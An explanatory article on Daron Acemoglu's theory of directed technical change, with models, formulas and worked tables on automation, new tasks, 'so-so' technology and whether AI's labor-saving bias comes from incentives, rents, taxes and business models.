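# Directed technical change and the argument that AI's labor-saving bias is a choice

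## How profit incentives decide which workers new technology favors

Directed technical change is an economic theory of why new technology raises the productivity of some workers, or other inputs to production, more than others. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has developed it since 1998. Its central claim is that inventors pursue profitable technologies, so prices, wages and market sizes help determine what kind of technology a society gets. Acemoglu and the economists Pascual Restrepo, Simon Johnson and David Autor have built on the theory to argue that AI's present tilt toward replacing workers comes from incentives, power and policy, and that people could change it.

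The argument that AI's labor-saving bias is a choice has four premises: innovation responds to incentives; replacing workers and creating new work for them are distinct directions for innovation, with different effects on labor; present incentives favor replacement more than is best for society; and policy can shift the direction at an acceptable cost. The first premise has the most mathematics behind it.

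A factor of production is an input such as labor, skilled labor or capital. Technology augments a factor when it has the same effect as adding more of that factor. For example, software that lets each accountant do the work of two augments accountants. Technology is biased toward a factor when it raises that factor's marginal product (what one more unit of it adds to output) relative to that of another factor. In a competitive market, pay follows marginal product, so biased technology shifts relative pay. A technology can augment a factor and still be biased against it. If firms need only a fixed amount of accounting, doubling what each accountant can do makes an additional accountant less valuable to them.

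The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one factor can replace another. If the relative price of two factors changes by 1 percent, firms change the ratio in which they use them by σ percent. Augmenting a factor raises its relative marginal product when σ is above 1, leaves it unchanged when σ is exactly 1, and lowers it when σ is below 1, as with the accountants.

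### Saving on the expensive factor

In *The Theory of Wages*, John Hicks (1932) asked why so many inventions seemed to save labor. He argued that capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, making labor relatively expensive, and that a change in relative prices spurs people to invent ways of using less of the factor that has become more expensive. Hicks distinguished these induced inventions from autonomous ones, which are not prompted by prices and which he supposed were split about evenly between saving labor and saving capital. He called an invention "labour-saving" if it raised the marginal product of capital more than that of labor, though labor's marginal product may well rise too.

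The economist Wilfred Salter objected to this reasoning in 1960. He argued that competitive firms hire each factor until its marginal product equals its price, so no factor is expensive compared with what it yields. An employer whose wage bill rises will therefore welcome any cut in total cost, whether it comes from using less labor or less capital. Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change*, consider this a semantic dispute, because Salter counted every design that existing science could support as already available, which left little to call "invention." Their point about the definition seems fair, but it doesn't explain why a firm would aim its research at one factor rather than another.

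In 1964, Charles Kennedy offered an explanation in which firms face an innovation possibilities frontier, a menu on which faster labor-augmenting progress means slower capital-augmenting progress. A firm that wants to cut its unit costs as fast as possible weights each kind of progress by the factor's share of total cost. If wages are 70 percent of cost, a 1 percent gain in labor productivity cuts costs by 0.7 percent, while the same gain for capital cuts them by only 0.3 percent. A larger labor share therefore leads firms to direct more research toward raising labor productivity. Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps then showed that such an economy settles into constant factor shares and purely labor-augmenting progress, as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is below 1. *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2001) treats these as lasting results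 of the 1960s work.

The problem with these models was that nobody in them paid for the research. William Nordhaus complained, in a line quoted by Thirtle and Ruttan, that competition could survive in them only if "a new book of blueprints falls from the sky every period". Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, explains why economists of the time could not just let firms maximize profits. When a firm chooses its technology as well as its labor and capital, doubling everything more than doubles output. A firm that takes prices as given would then want to expand without limit, so the problem has no sensible solution. By 1990, economists such as Paul Romer had avoided this by separating the firms that use technology from those that invent it, and giving each inventor a monopoly whose profits pay for the research. Acemoglu adopted this approach and added a choice of what to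 invent.

### Where the profits are

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) contains the standard version of the model. Firms make a final product out of two goods. Unskilled workers (L) make one and skilled workers (Z) make the other, though Z can also stand for capital. Each group uses machines that the other can't use. Technology is the number of machine types available, N_L for unskilled workers and N_Z for skilled workers. Having more types of machines makes a group more productive.

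Whoever invents a new type of machine has a monopoly on it and rents it out at a fixed markup over cost. Two things determine how many machines the inventor can place. Firms want more of them when the good they help to make sells for more, and when more people are there to operate them. Write p for the price of a good and β for the share of its revenue that goes to the workers who make it. In a steady state, the value of inventing a machine for skilled workers, relative to one for unskilled workers, is

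V_Z / V_L = (p_Z / p_L)^(1/β) × (Z / L).

The price term creates the price effect, which makes it more profitable to invent for the scarcer factor because scarcity makes that factor's product expensive. The quantity term creates the market size effect, which favors inventing for the more abundant factor because each invention has more users. Hicks and the economists of the 1960s recognized the price effect, but the market size effect was new. It arises because an inventor pays for a design only once, however many people use it.

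These effects pull against each other. If a country trains more skilled workers, the market for their machines grows, but the good they make becomes more plentiful and its price falls. Replacing the prices with the quantities that determine them shows which effect wins. Leaving out constants,

V_Z / V_L ∝ (N_Z / N_L)^(−1/σ) × (Z / L)^((σ−1)/σ).

When σ is above 1, the exponent on Z/L is positive, so the market size effect outweighs the price effect and inventors develop technology for the abundant factor. When σ is below 1, the price effect is larger and they develop it for the scarce factor instead. The exponent on N_Z/N_L is negative, so each additional machine for skilled workers makes the next one less profitable, because the good those workers produce becomes more plentiful.

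Relative pay follows a similar formula:

w_Z / w_L ∝ (N_Z / N_L)^((σ−1)/σ) × (Z / L)^(−1/σ).

With technology fixed, a larger relative supply of skilled workers lowers their relative wage, with an elasticity of −1/σ. When technology can change, research shifts until inventions for skilled and unskilled workers are equally profitable. If past research makes neither kind of invention relatively cheaper, this happens when N_Z/N_L is proportional to (Z/L)^(σ−1). Substituting this into the wage formula gives a long-run relative wage proportional to (Z/L)^(σ−2).

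It helps to see this with numbers. The table shows what happens when the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers doubles.

| σ | Machine types for Z relative to L | Relative wage of Z, technology fixed | Relative wage of Z, after technology adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −75% | −65% |
| 1 | no change | −50% | −50% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −37% | −29% |
| 2.5 | +183% | −24% | +41% |

Unless σ is 1, technology adjusts in a way that helps the factor that has become more abundant. Acemoglu calls this weak induced bias. It holds even in the row for σ = 0.5, where inventors move away from skilled workers but skilled workers still gain. As in the accountants example, when σ is below 1, augmenting unskilled workers lowers their relative marginal product, so research aimed at the scarce group ends up biased toward the plentiful one.

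Weak bias also supports Hicks's conclusion, though by different reasoning. If capital grows faster than labor, technology becomes biased toward capital, which is what Hicks meant by labor-saving invention. The weak bias result doesn't depend much on this model's specific assumptions. According to Acemoglu, his 2007 work extended it to technologies that do not augment any one factor.

Strong induced bias, meaning that the long-run demand curve for skilled workers slopes upward, is the more surprising possibility. It occurs when σ is above 2. In the row for σ = 2.5, skilled workers become twice as plentiful relative to unskilled workers, yet once technology has adjusted, their relative wage is about 41 percent higher than at the start. When σ is 1.5, the same increase in supply first lowers the relative wage by about 37 percent, and the adjustment in technology then raises it to about 29 percent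 below where it began.

### When research builds on itself

In the model so far, past research has not made either kind of invention easier relative to the other. In practice, engineers who have spent a decade on one kind of machine probably find the next one of that kind easier to develop. Acemoglu calls this state dependence and measures it with a number δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0, past work of either kind helps both lines of research equally. At δ = 1, it helps only research of the same kind. The productivity of research for Z relative to research for L is proportional to (N_Z/N_L)^δ.

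State dependence makes technology respond more strongly to factor supplies. The long-run elasticity of the relative wage with respect to Z/L becomes (σ − 2 + δ)/(1 − δσ), so strong bias now requires only that σ exceed 2 − δ.

A lead in machines for skilled workers makes further research on them more productive, by a factor of the lead raised to the power δ, but makes each machine less profitable, by a factor of the lead raised to the power 1/σ. If 1/σ is larger, the fall in profit outweighs the gain in productivity, and the economy returns to a mix of both kinds of research. If δ is larger, meaning σ is above 1/δ, every lead widens until all research goes in one direction, and the early lead may decide which. This is the formal basis for saying that a society can lock itself into one path of technology.

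How easily lock-in in this strict sense occurs depends on δ. To take two illustrative values, lock-in would require a σ above 5 if δ were 0.2, but only above 1.25 if δ were 0.8. Below the lock-in threshold, a bad direction is not permanent, but the effect of a temporary push toward a better one also fades, because factor supplies and the relative costs of research pull the mix of technologies back to where it was. Acemoglu wrote in 2001 that existing data could not settle how strong state dependence is, and that studies of patent citations suggested only that it exists.

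The long-run wage is also sensitive to σ. With δ held at 0.2 for illustration, the long-run elasticity is about −0.56 if σ is 1.4 and about 0.33 if σ is 2. Doubling the relative number of skilled workers would eventually cut their relative wage by about a third at a σ of 1.4, but raise it by about a quarter at a σ of 2. At this δ, strong bias starts at a σ of 1.8.

The theory is best known for explaining why the college premium, meaning how much more graduates earn than other workers, rose in the United States over the six decades that Acemoglu examines, even as the share of workers with a college education rose steeply. The premium fell in the 1970s, when a large wave of graduates entered the labor market, then climbed sharply in the 1980s. In Acemoglu's interpretation, the economy first moved down the demand curve for a fixed technology, and inventors then responded to the larger market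 for tools that graduates use, which raised the premium along the long-run curve.

Directed technical change is an attractive account, partly because the rival explanations have weaknesses that Acemoglu points out. One is that technology happened to become more skill-biased just as the supply of skills surged, which treats the timing as a coincidence. Another, following Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, is that new technology always needs skilled people to absorb it, but weaving machines and the assembly line replaced skilled workers. Directed technical change can account for those cases. Unskilled workers were pouring into British cities in the early nineteenth century, which gave inventors a growing market for machines that such workers could run.

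Still, the college premium ended higher than it began, which requires strong bias or another force pushing the same way. With σ at 1.4, the model produces only a fall and a partial recovery. Many theories could also explain a single rise and fall in one country. The college premium shows that the mechanism could be large, but direct tests of whether inventors respond to factor prices are better evidence that it exists.

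### Two gaps in the model

The model by itself shows that the direction of technology depends on incentives, but not that those incentives are wrong. Monopoly makes machines too expensive, but the markup is the same on both kinds, so it does not tilt research toward either. An argument for redirecting research therefore has to include something that affects the two directions unequally, such as a tax system that taxes payrolls more heavily than machines.

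The other gap in the 2002 model is that all its machines work alongside people and none takes over a job. A new machine for skilled workers even raises unskilled wages, because it makes the skilled good more plentiful and the unskilled good relatively scarce. Unskilled workers may fall behind skilled workers, but the machine does not make them poorer. The model is therefore a poor fit for software that does what an employee used to do.

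*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) fills part of the gap. The question in the title comes from economic history. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American industry mechanized faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American labor was scarce, and Robert Allen attributes the spinning jenny and the water frame to high wages in eighteenth-century Britain. Expensive workers give firms a reason to invent substitutes for them, but scarce labor also means fewer people to use a new machine and lower profits for the firms that might buy it. In most standard growth models, scarcity slows innovation.

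Acemoglu calls technology strongly labor-saving if an advance lowers the marginal product of labor, and strongly labor-complementary if an advance raises it. Hicks considered a similar definition but set it aside, because he cared about relative shares and thought that most inventions raised the marginal products of both labor and capital. In the main version of Acemoglu's 2010 model, a monopolist chooses a level of technology θ to maximize G(L, Z, θ) − C(θ), where G is production, L is labor, Z is all other factors and C is the cost of developing the technology. The theorem on labor scarcity follows from how θ and L interact in G. If technology is strongly labor-saving, having fewer workers raises the return to a better technology, so scarcity encourages advances, whereas it discourages them if technology is strongly labor-complementary.

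Technology is rarely strongly labor-saving in textbook models. With the widely used Cobb-Douglas production function, in which σ equals 1, technology is always labor-complementary. If doubling labor and capital doubles output, technology that augments capital cannot be strongly labor-saving either. Technology that augments labor can be, but only when σ is low. For example, if labor earns twice as much as capital, σ has to be below one third. Strongly labor-saving technology arises naturally only in models where machines take over tasks that people used to perform. In one such model, where land or some other fixed factor also limits production, technology is always strongly labor-saving.

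One objection is that wages have risen enormously over two centuries of technical progress, which suggests that technology has mostly complemented labor. Acemoglu grants this, but replies that accumulated past advances may keep pushing wages up even while the next decision to automate, taken alone, pushes them down. That seems logically sound, but it leaves open how much actual technology is labor-saving. Acemoglu allows that technology may have been labor-saving in industrializing Britain and America but may no longer be so today.

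Where it does hold, high wages speed up automation whatever their source. Acemoglu gives an example in which raising the level of technology, θ, shifts work from labor to capital. The market wage starts at 4 and θ at 3/4. When a government imposes a minimum wage of 5, firms and inventors raise θ to 4/5, and employment falls by about 49 percent. If θ had stayed at 3/4, the same minimum wage would have cut employment by about 28 percent.

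## Automation, new tasks and "so-so" technology

The 2002 model can't describe machines that take over people's jobs. To do this, Acemoglu and Restrepo start from tasks in *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016, final version 2018). Either people or capital can perform each task, such as scanning groceries or drafting a contract. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) presents a simpler version of the model.

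The model ranks tasks by how much better people are at them than machines. Capital performs the tasks below a boundary, I, and labor performs those above it. Automation raises I, but a task moves to capital only when a machine exists that can do it for less than a worker. New tasks, such as the programming work that computers created, enter at the top of the range, N, where people have the advantage. Each new task raises N and makes an old one at the bottom obsolete, so the range always runs from N − 1 to N.

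In the simplest case all tasks have equal weight, and firms spend the same amount on each. The labor share, s, is then the fraction of tasks that people do, N − I. With Y for output and L for the number of workers, the wage is

W = s × Y / L.

Automation lowers the labor share, s, which is the displacement effect. It also cuts costs, so firms produce more and demand more labor for the tasks that people still do. This productivity effect raises output, Y, in the formula. New tasks raise s again, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Without new tasks, automation raises wages only if output per worker rises proportionally more than the labor share falls.

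### When the machine is barely cheaper

A firm has reason to automate a task once a machine costs even slightly less than a worker. The displacement effect depends on how many tasks move from workers to machines, and the productivity effect depends on how much the firm saves on each. Automation is "so-so" when the machine is barely cheaper than the worker, because it then displaces workers with almost no productivity gain. Workers are therefore worse off with a so-so machine than with a much cheaper one that does the same tasks.

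Self-checkout and automated phone menus are the standard examples of "so-so" technology. A supermarket saves on cashiers but pays for the machines and for staff to watch over them, and the shoppers do the scanning. A phone menu lets a company employ fewer operators, but callers take longer to reach someone who can help. Companies don't count the shoppers' or callers' time in their accounts, and the savings might disappear if they did.

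Suppose automation reduces the share of tasks done by people from 70 to 65 percent, with the amounts of capital and labor fixed. Displacement alone cuts wages by about 7.1 percent, in proportion to the fall in people's share of tasks. The newly automated tasks are 5 percent of the total, so if machines lower their cost by 5 percent, output rises by only about 0.25 percent. The table extends the calculation to cheaper machines.

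| Cost of the machines relative to labor | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.3% | −6.9% | 65% |
| 70% | +1.8% | −5.5% | 65% |
| 50% | +3.5% | −3.9% | 65% |
| 25% | +7.2% | −0.5% | 65% |
| 10% | +12.2% | +4.2% | 65% |

Wages avoid falling only if the machines cost no more than about 23 percent of what labor did. These first-order figures leave out the rise in the price of capital as firms spread a fixed stock of it over more tasks, which would reduce the savings. The labor share falls to 65 percent however good the machines are.

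### When capital can grow

The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption that the stock of capital is fixed. The main theoretical objection is based on the point that investors will build more machines if machines are profitable. Caselli and Manning (2019) complain in *Robot arithmetic* that claims of harm to the average worker rest largely on verbal arguments, and they use formal models to check those claims.

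Competition keeps the price of a product equal to its cost, which consists of wages and payments for capital. In the long run, savers supply as much capital as firms want at a given rate of return, so capital doesn't become more expensive. If a new technology lowers costs at the current wage, firms can profit by expanding, and they compete for labor, the one input that remains scarce, until higher wages have absorbed the whole saving. If all labor is of one kind, any cost saving, however small, raises wages in the long run. More generally, Caselli and Manning show that average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, a condition the data support.

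Acemoglu and Restrepo can accept this, since the productivity gains in their own model also go to labor once capital has adjusted. In the example with a 5 percent saving, an elastic supply of capital turns the 6.9 percent fall in wages into a rise of about 0.4 percent. Capital per worker has to grow by roughly a quarter first, which could take years. So the objection refutes the claim that so-so automation permanently lowers the average wage, but workers gain very little and the labor share is still 65 percent.

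With several kinds of worker, automation can raise the average wage while lowering the wages of workers whose tasks it takes over. Suppose clerks and nurses each do 35 percent of tasks, in equal numbers and at equal pay, and neither can do the other's job. Machines then take over 5 percentage points of the clerks' share and do those tasks at 5 percent lower cost. Even after capital has fully adjusted, clerks' wages are 7.6 percent lower and nurses' wages 7.8 percent higher. The average wage rises by 0.1 percent, as the objection requires. If clerks could retrain as nurses at no cost, everyone's wages would rise by 0.4 percent instead.

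The claim that automation lowers wages therefore holds only for particular groups of workers, and for the average worker while capital is catching up. The evidence fits this narrower claim best. In an interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu pointed to American workers in tasks that industrial robots took over, such as welding and painting, whose wages fell nationally and in local labor markets. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, asked how often automation had lowered real wages as a whole in any rich country since the Second World War. Acemoglu answered that national wage figures combine the effects of automation with those of everything else that happened, including new tasks. That is fair, but it also means that those figures can't do much to confirm the theory.

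They also disagreed about the labor share. Cowen cited a study of France up to 2019 by Barany, Patel and Siegel, which found that automation had not harmed it, and said that the American share, adjusted for equity pay, had only slipped from 62 to 60 percent. Acemoglu, who had not seen the French study, said that his own papers and another 20 or 30 found that the share fell within firms or industries. He conceded that shifts of business between companies complicate the matter at the national level. The model's prediction seems well supported for the firms and industries that automate, but much less certain for whole economies.

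### Whether new tasks keep up

The 2018 model is one explanation for why automation since the Industrial Revolution has not exhausted the supply of work. When machines take over tasks, labor becomes cheaper relative to its productivity. That makes further automation less profitable and inventing new tasks for people more profitable, so researchers shift toward new tasks. Through this directed technical change, the economy can return to a stable path after a burst of automation, with the two kinds of innovation advancing together.

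This self-correcting force has limits. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, the economy automates every task. The force also corrects a temporary burst of automation better than a lasting change in what is easy to invent. If automation becomes permanently easier to develop than new tasks, the economy settles on a path with a lower labor share. In a plain-language brief, *The Race between man and machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) say there is no guarantee that the force is powerful enough.

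Cowen raised a different difficulty, that new tasks often come from machines and computers themselves. If one invention both destroys and creates work, it's harder to treat automation and new tasks as separate directions. Acemoglu agreed about where new tasks come from but replied that the mix of automation and new tasks still depends on what companies decide to do. He said that when Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers brought in robots, they also redesigned jobs to create new tasks, and American companies did not. If he is right, the two directions are partly separable, but part of the choice lies with the employer who installs the technology rather than with its inventor.

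*Automation and New Tasks* estimates how the balance has changed in the United States. It measures labor demand by the inflation-adjusted wage bill per person and splits the growth of that wage bill into parts. The table gives the main parts in percent per year.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
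| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

For four decades after World War II, displacement and reinstatement almost cancelled out, and labor demand grew with productivity. After 1987, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down, with a net effect of reducing labor demand by about 0.35 percent a year. Productivity growth also slowed, as one would expect if much of the automation was so-so, though many other things could have caused the slowdown.

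Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labor share, rather than by counting machines or new jobs. They removed what changes in wages and capital prices could explain, then classed any remaining fall over a five-year period as displacement and any remaining rise as reinstatement. If an industry had both in the same period, only the difference shows up. Anything else that lowers an industry's labor share, such as greater market power, can be mistaken for automation. Acemoglu told Cowen that "we did not have fantastic measures of new task creation" and that later work by Autor and others has much better data. By his account, 40 to 50 percent of the work Americans do today is related to new tasks, which suggests that reinstatement has been very large.

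### Is AI so-so?

Acemoglu's best-known estimate for AI, from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is that it will profitably automate about 5 percent of work within ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* explains that the estimate combines findings from two studies. A 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania found that AI might affect about 20 percent of American job tasks. A 2024 study led by researchers at MIT FutureTech found that about 23 percent of the tasks computer vision could eventually automate would be profitable to automate within ten years. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6 percent.

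The productivity effect then depends on how much AI saves in labor costs on each task. Acemoglu took his estimate from experiments that gave AI tools to workers. The savings in these experiments averaged around 30 percent, according to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Acemoglu scaled the figure down because labor is only part of the cost of a task. He estimated a productivity gain of roughly 0.05 percent a year and a rise in GDP of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

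With these inputs, AI looks fairly close to a "so-so" technology. In the fixed-capital example above, machines that cost 70 percent as much as labor lower wages by 5.5 percent. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured people working with AI, not AI replacing them.

Acemoglu revisited the estimate in a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026) published in translation. The 20 percent now refers to simple office and cognitive work that AI should be able to automate by the end of the decade. He expects only a quarter of that work to actually be automated within ten years, a claim he now bases on the spread of electricity and computers as well as on computer vision. He grants that models have advanced much faster than he expected, but says few easily adopted applications have followed.

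His other statements that month were not quite consistent with 5 percent. He told Cowen that he would revise his numbers up "a little bit, but not radically." The journalist Benjamin Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, quotes him as saying that AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. Ten percent is twice the original figure, though some of the gap may arise because firms won't find it profitable to automate every task AI can do.

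The inputs were bound to become outdated. The 20 percent reflects what researchers in 2023 thought language models could do. The 23 percent comes from computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a system built for one purpose. The developer of a general language model can spread its cost over millions of users. The result also depends on what counts as exposed. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* uses Acemoglu's framework and draws on the same research behind the 20 percent, but counts a whole job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. By that definition, about 42 percent of current jobs are potentially exposed. Multiplying that by the 23 percent would give nearly 10 percent. Jobs and tasks are different units, so this only roughly indicates how much the definition matters.

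AI models have become much more capable since then. METR, which evaluates them, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the figure at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and failing half the time would be unacceptable in most jobs. But a system that can finish several days' work, even unreliably, is very different from a phone menu. Where checking its output is cheap, the saving could be far more than 30 percent.

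Acemoglu replies that new capabilities take a long time to reach the economy. London and New York had central power stations by the early 1880s, yet only about half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. He also cites the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which he has used for dictation since 1997. It was already about 95 percent accurate then, and he thinks consumers saw little improvement over the next two decades, largely because of a series of corporate failures. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) quotes him as writing that several studies "failed to find much in the way of productivity gains" at most companies using AI. This is a good argument about timing, but a weaker one that AI will be so-so once companies have learned to use it, particularly since electricity did not turn out to be a so-so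 technology.

So the criticism that AI is so-so looks weaker than it did in 2024, at least for software and similar work. The criticism that it displaces workers is no weaker, because a more capable system can take over more tasks. If AI cut labor's share of tasks by half, from 70 to 35 percent, and capital stayed fixed, AI would have to do the automated tasks for less than about 14 percent of what labor cost, on average, for wages not to fall. The threshold in the smaller example was 23 percent.

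Large savings also don't protect the people whose tasks disappear, at least at first. If machines took the clerks' 5 percentage points of tasks at a tenth of the cost, the average wage would rise by 4.2 percent even before capital grew, while the clerks' own wages would fall by 3.8 percent. With time and enough new capital, the clerks' wages would also rise above their original level, but only if automation went no further.

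Any displacement in the employment data so far seems to be narrow. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This gap alone can't show whether employers in those fields are hiring fewer beginners because of AI or for other reasons. But it is what one would expect from the model with several kinds of worker, with a large loss for one group that barely affects the total.

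## Whether markets automate more than is good for society

A company that replaces clerks with software hurts the clerks, but it may still be making the best use of labor and machines for society as a whole. Displacement alone therefore does not prove that a market has failed. Anyone who argues that markets automate too much has to identify something that makes automation more profitable than it is worth to society.

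*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) extends the 2002 model to compare the mix of technologies that the market produces with the mix that a planner would choose if the planner controlled only what scientists work on. Scientists choose between two kinds of technology, here automation (A) and tools that make workers more productive (W). The two mixes differ because inventors care about their own profit margins and ignore harm to other people.

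Write n for the amount of automation technology relative to worker tools, m for the share of the sale price that an inventor keeps as profit, and τ for the harm a technology does to others as a fraction of its benefit to output. Then

n_best / n_market = [(m_W / m_A) × (1 − τ_A) / (1 − τ_W)]^(σ/(1−δσ)).

The exponent magnifies small distortions. It rises with σ, the elasticity of substitution, and with δ, the state dependence of research. Acemoglu estimates both from patents in 66 countries between 1986 and 2015. Inventors shifted toward automation where the workforce was aging faster. In the long run, 1 percent more aging led to a shift of about 1.14 percent, which is fairly direct evidence that inventors respond to scarce labor. The estimates imply a σ of 1.69 and a δ of 0.23, which make the exponent about 2.8.

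Acemoglu assumes equal profit margins and puts the harm from automation at 7 percent. He then finds that the best ratio of automation to other technology is 18 percent below the market's, and that the distortion costs society about 1 percent of consumption. His alternative estimates of the gap range from 9 to 66 percent, and he asks readers to treat them all with caution.

The 7 percent figure has a more serious problem. Acemoglu starts with the finding that people who lose their jobs typically take a pay cut of about 15 percent. He treats this as the amount by which their old wage exceeded the value of their time. He multiplies it by the effect of robots on employment, using 0.39 for the fall in the employment rate from one more robot per thousand workers, 0.73 for the stock of robots and 0.63 for the employment rate. The result, 0.15 × 0.39 × 0.73 / 0.63, is about 0.07.

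The units don't seem to match. The 0.39 must be in percentage points, since one robot per thousand workers can't put 39 percent of people out of work, but the 0.63 is a fraction. As written, the calculation implies that doubling the number of robots would eliminate about 45 percent of jobs, when the correct figure is about 0.45 percent. With consistent units, the harm is 0.07 percent and the gap shrinks from 18 percent to about 0.2 percent. Acemoglu also leaves out an adjustment that would increase the harm, but including it would still leave the gap below 1 percent. Robots are only a small part of automation, so the true figure could be much higher. Still, the model is better evidence of how a distortion would work than of how large it is.

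### Wages above what workers could earn elsewhere

A firm deciding whether to automate compares the cost of a machine with the wage it pays. When the worker stays in the job, society gives up only what that worker would produce elsewhere. The wage exceeds this amount when the job pays a rent, meaning a premium over the worker's next best option, perhaps because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. Suppose a job pays $27 an hour and the worker's next best job pays $20. If a machine can do the work for $25 an hour, the firm saves $2 by automating. But society spends $25 on the machine and gains only $20 of work elsewhere, so it loses $5.

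*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) estimates how much this has mattered in the United States. Firms save the most by automating jobs with high rents, meaning jobs that pay well above what the workers could earn elsewhere, so automation tends to push workers out of those jobs. In the model, this makes the economy less efficient, because high wages have already led firms to hire too few people for that work.

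Acemoglu and Restrepo's data cover 500 demographic groups from 1980 to 2016. Within groups exposed to automation, wage losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles, as one would expect if the better-paid members lost jobs that paid rents. They also estimate the rents directly, using pay differences between industries and occupations, pay cuts after job loss, and two measures of how rarely people quit. The results range from about 19 to 45 percent, and their central estimate is that automated jobs paid 35 percent more than the workers' time was worth elsewhere.

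If r is the rent and s is the saving as a share of labor cost, society's net gain, relative to the worker's next best wage, is roughly (1 + r)s − r. With a rent of 35 percent, automation has to save more than about 26 percent of labor cost to benefit society. The table uses this formula to show the share of the saving that lost rents cancel. When that share exceeds 100 percent, automation makes the economy less productive.

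| Cost saving from automation | Rent of 20% | Rent of 35% | Rent of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 167% | 259% | 333% |
| 30% | 56% | 86% | 111% |
| 50% | 33% | 52% | 67% |
| 70% | 24% | 37% | 48% |

The full model, which includes effects between groups and industries, gives similar results. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that lost rents cancelled 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains. Cost savings alone would have raised productivity by 3 percent over the 36 years, but the net gain was 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

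These figures depend on a 30 percent saving from industrial robots, which Acemoglu and Restrepo apply to every industry for lack of better data. The figures also depend on rents staying fixed. If workers had accepted lower wages to keep their jobs, firms would have had less reason to automate.

Pay cuts after job loss seem the most convincing of the four measures of rents, because they compare the same people's pay in different jobs, whereas a pay gap between two industries may only reflect differences in workers' ability. The job-loss measure puts the rent at about 20 percent, which still cancels 60 percent of the gains.

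This is the best evidence that firms have automated too much in the past. It is less informative about AI, because nobody has comparable estimates of the rents in jobs that AI might take over. High pay for a scarce skill doesn't count as a rent. If AI saves far more than 30 percent, as it may in software, lost rents will offset a smaller share of the benefit.

### Taxes on labor and machines

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that taxes also encourage firms to use machines instead of workers. Sara Brown's summary for MIT Sloan gives average tax rates of 25 percent on labor and, in the 2000s and 2010s, 5 percent on capital such as equipment, software and buildings. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* puts the labor rate above 28.5 percent. The gap is large by either estimate and has probably remained so, since Congress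 in 2025 permanently restored full, immediate write-offs for equipment, which it had been phasing out.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with optimal taxes would raise employment by about 4 percent and the labor share by about 0.8 percentage points. They took the tax rates from data but used a model to estimate the effect on employment.

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2020) disputes the comparison of tax rates and warns that higher taxes on equipment would slow wage growth. The warning is plausible, given Caselli and Manning's result that cheaper investment goods raise average wages in the long run. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument omits the useful work cashiers can do once self-checkout frees them.

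The second objection is stronger than it may look. If a cashier moves to another job, the new employer also pays wages and payroll taxes, and hires the cashier only if the work is worth that much. Payroll taxes therefore lead firms to automate too much only if some displaced workers stop working or work less. This means the tax argument depends on automation reducing total employment, which is harder to show than workers moving between jobs.

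### Path dependence, business models and ideology

The patent estimates also imply that research on automation is well short of locking in through path dependence, with δ at 0.23 and σ at 1.69. State dependence does enlarge other distortions. In Acemoglu's formula, a harm of 7 percent would produce a gap of about 12 percent without state dependence and 18 percent with it. But state dependence affects automation and worker tools equally, so it can't explain a tilt toward automation by itself.

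In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) suggest that business models cause the bias toward automation. Leading AI companies have become good at selling automation software to other businesses, which gives them a reason to keep making it. Startups follow because they build on those companies' platforms and hope to sell to them.

This may be right, but they don't measure it. *Distorted Innovation* shows how it could be measured, using health care as an example. Makers of curative technologies keep about 63 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, compared with 32 cents for makers of preventive ones. There is no such comparison for AI. A company selling access to a general model also may not prefer automation, since it earns money whether its customers use the model to replace their staff or to help them do their work.

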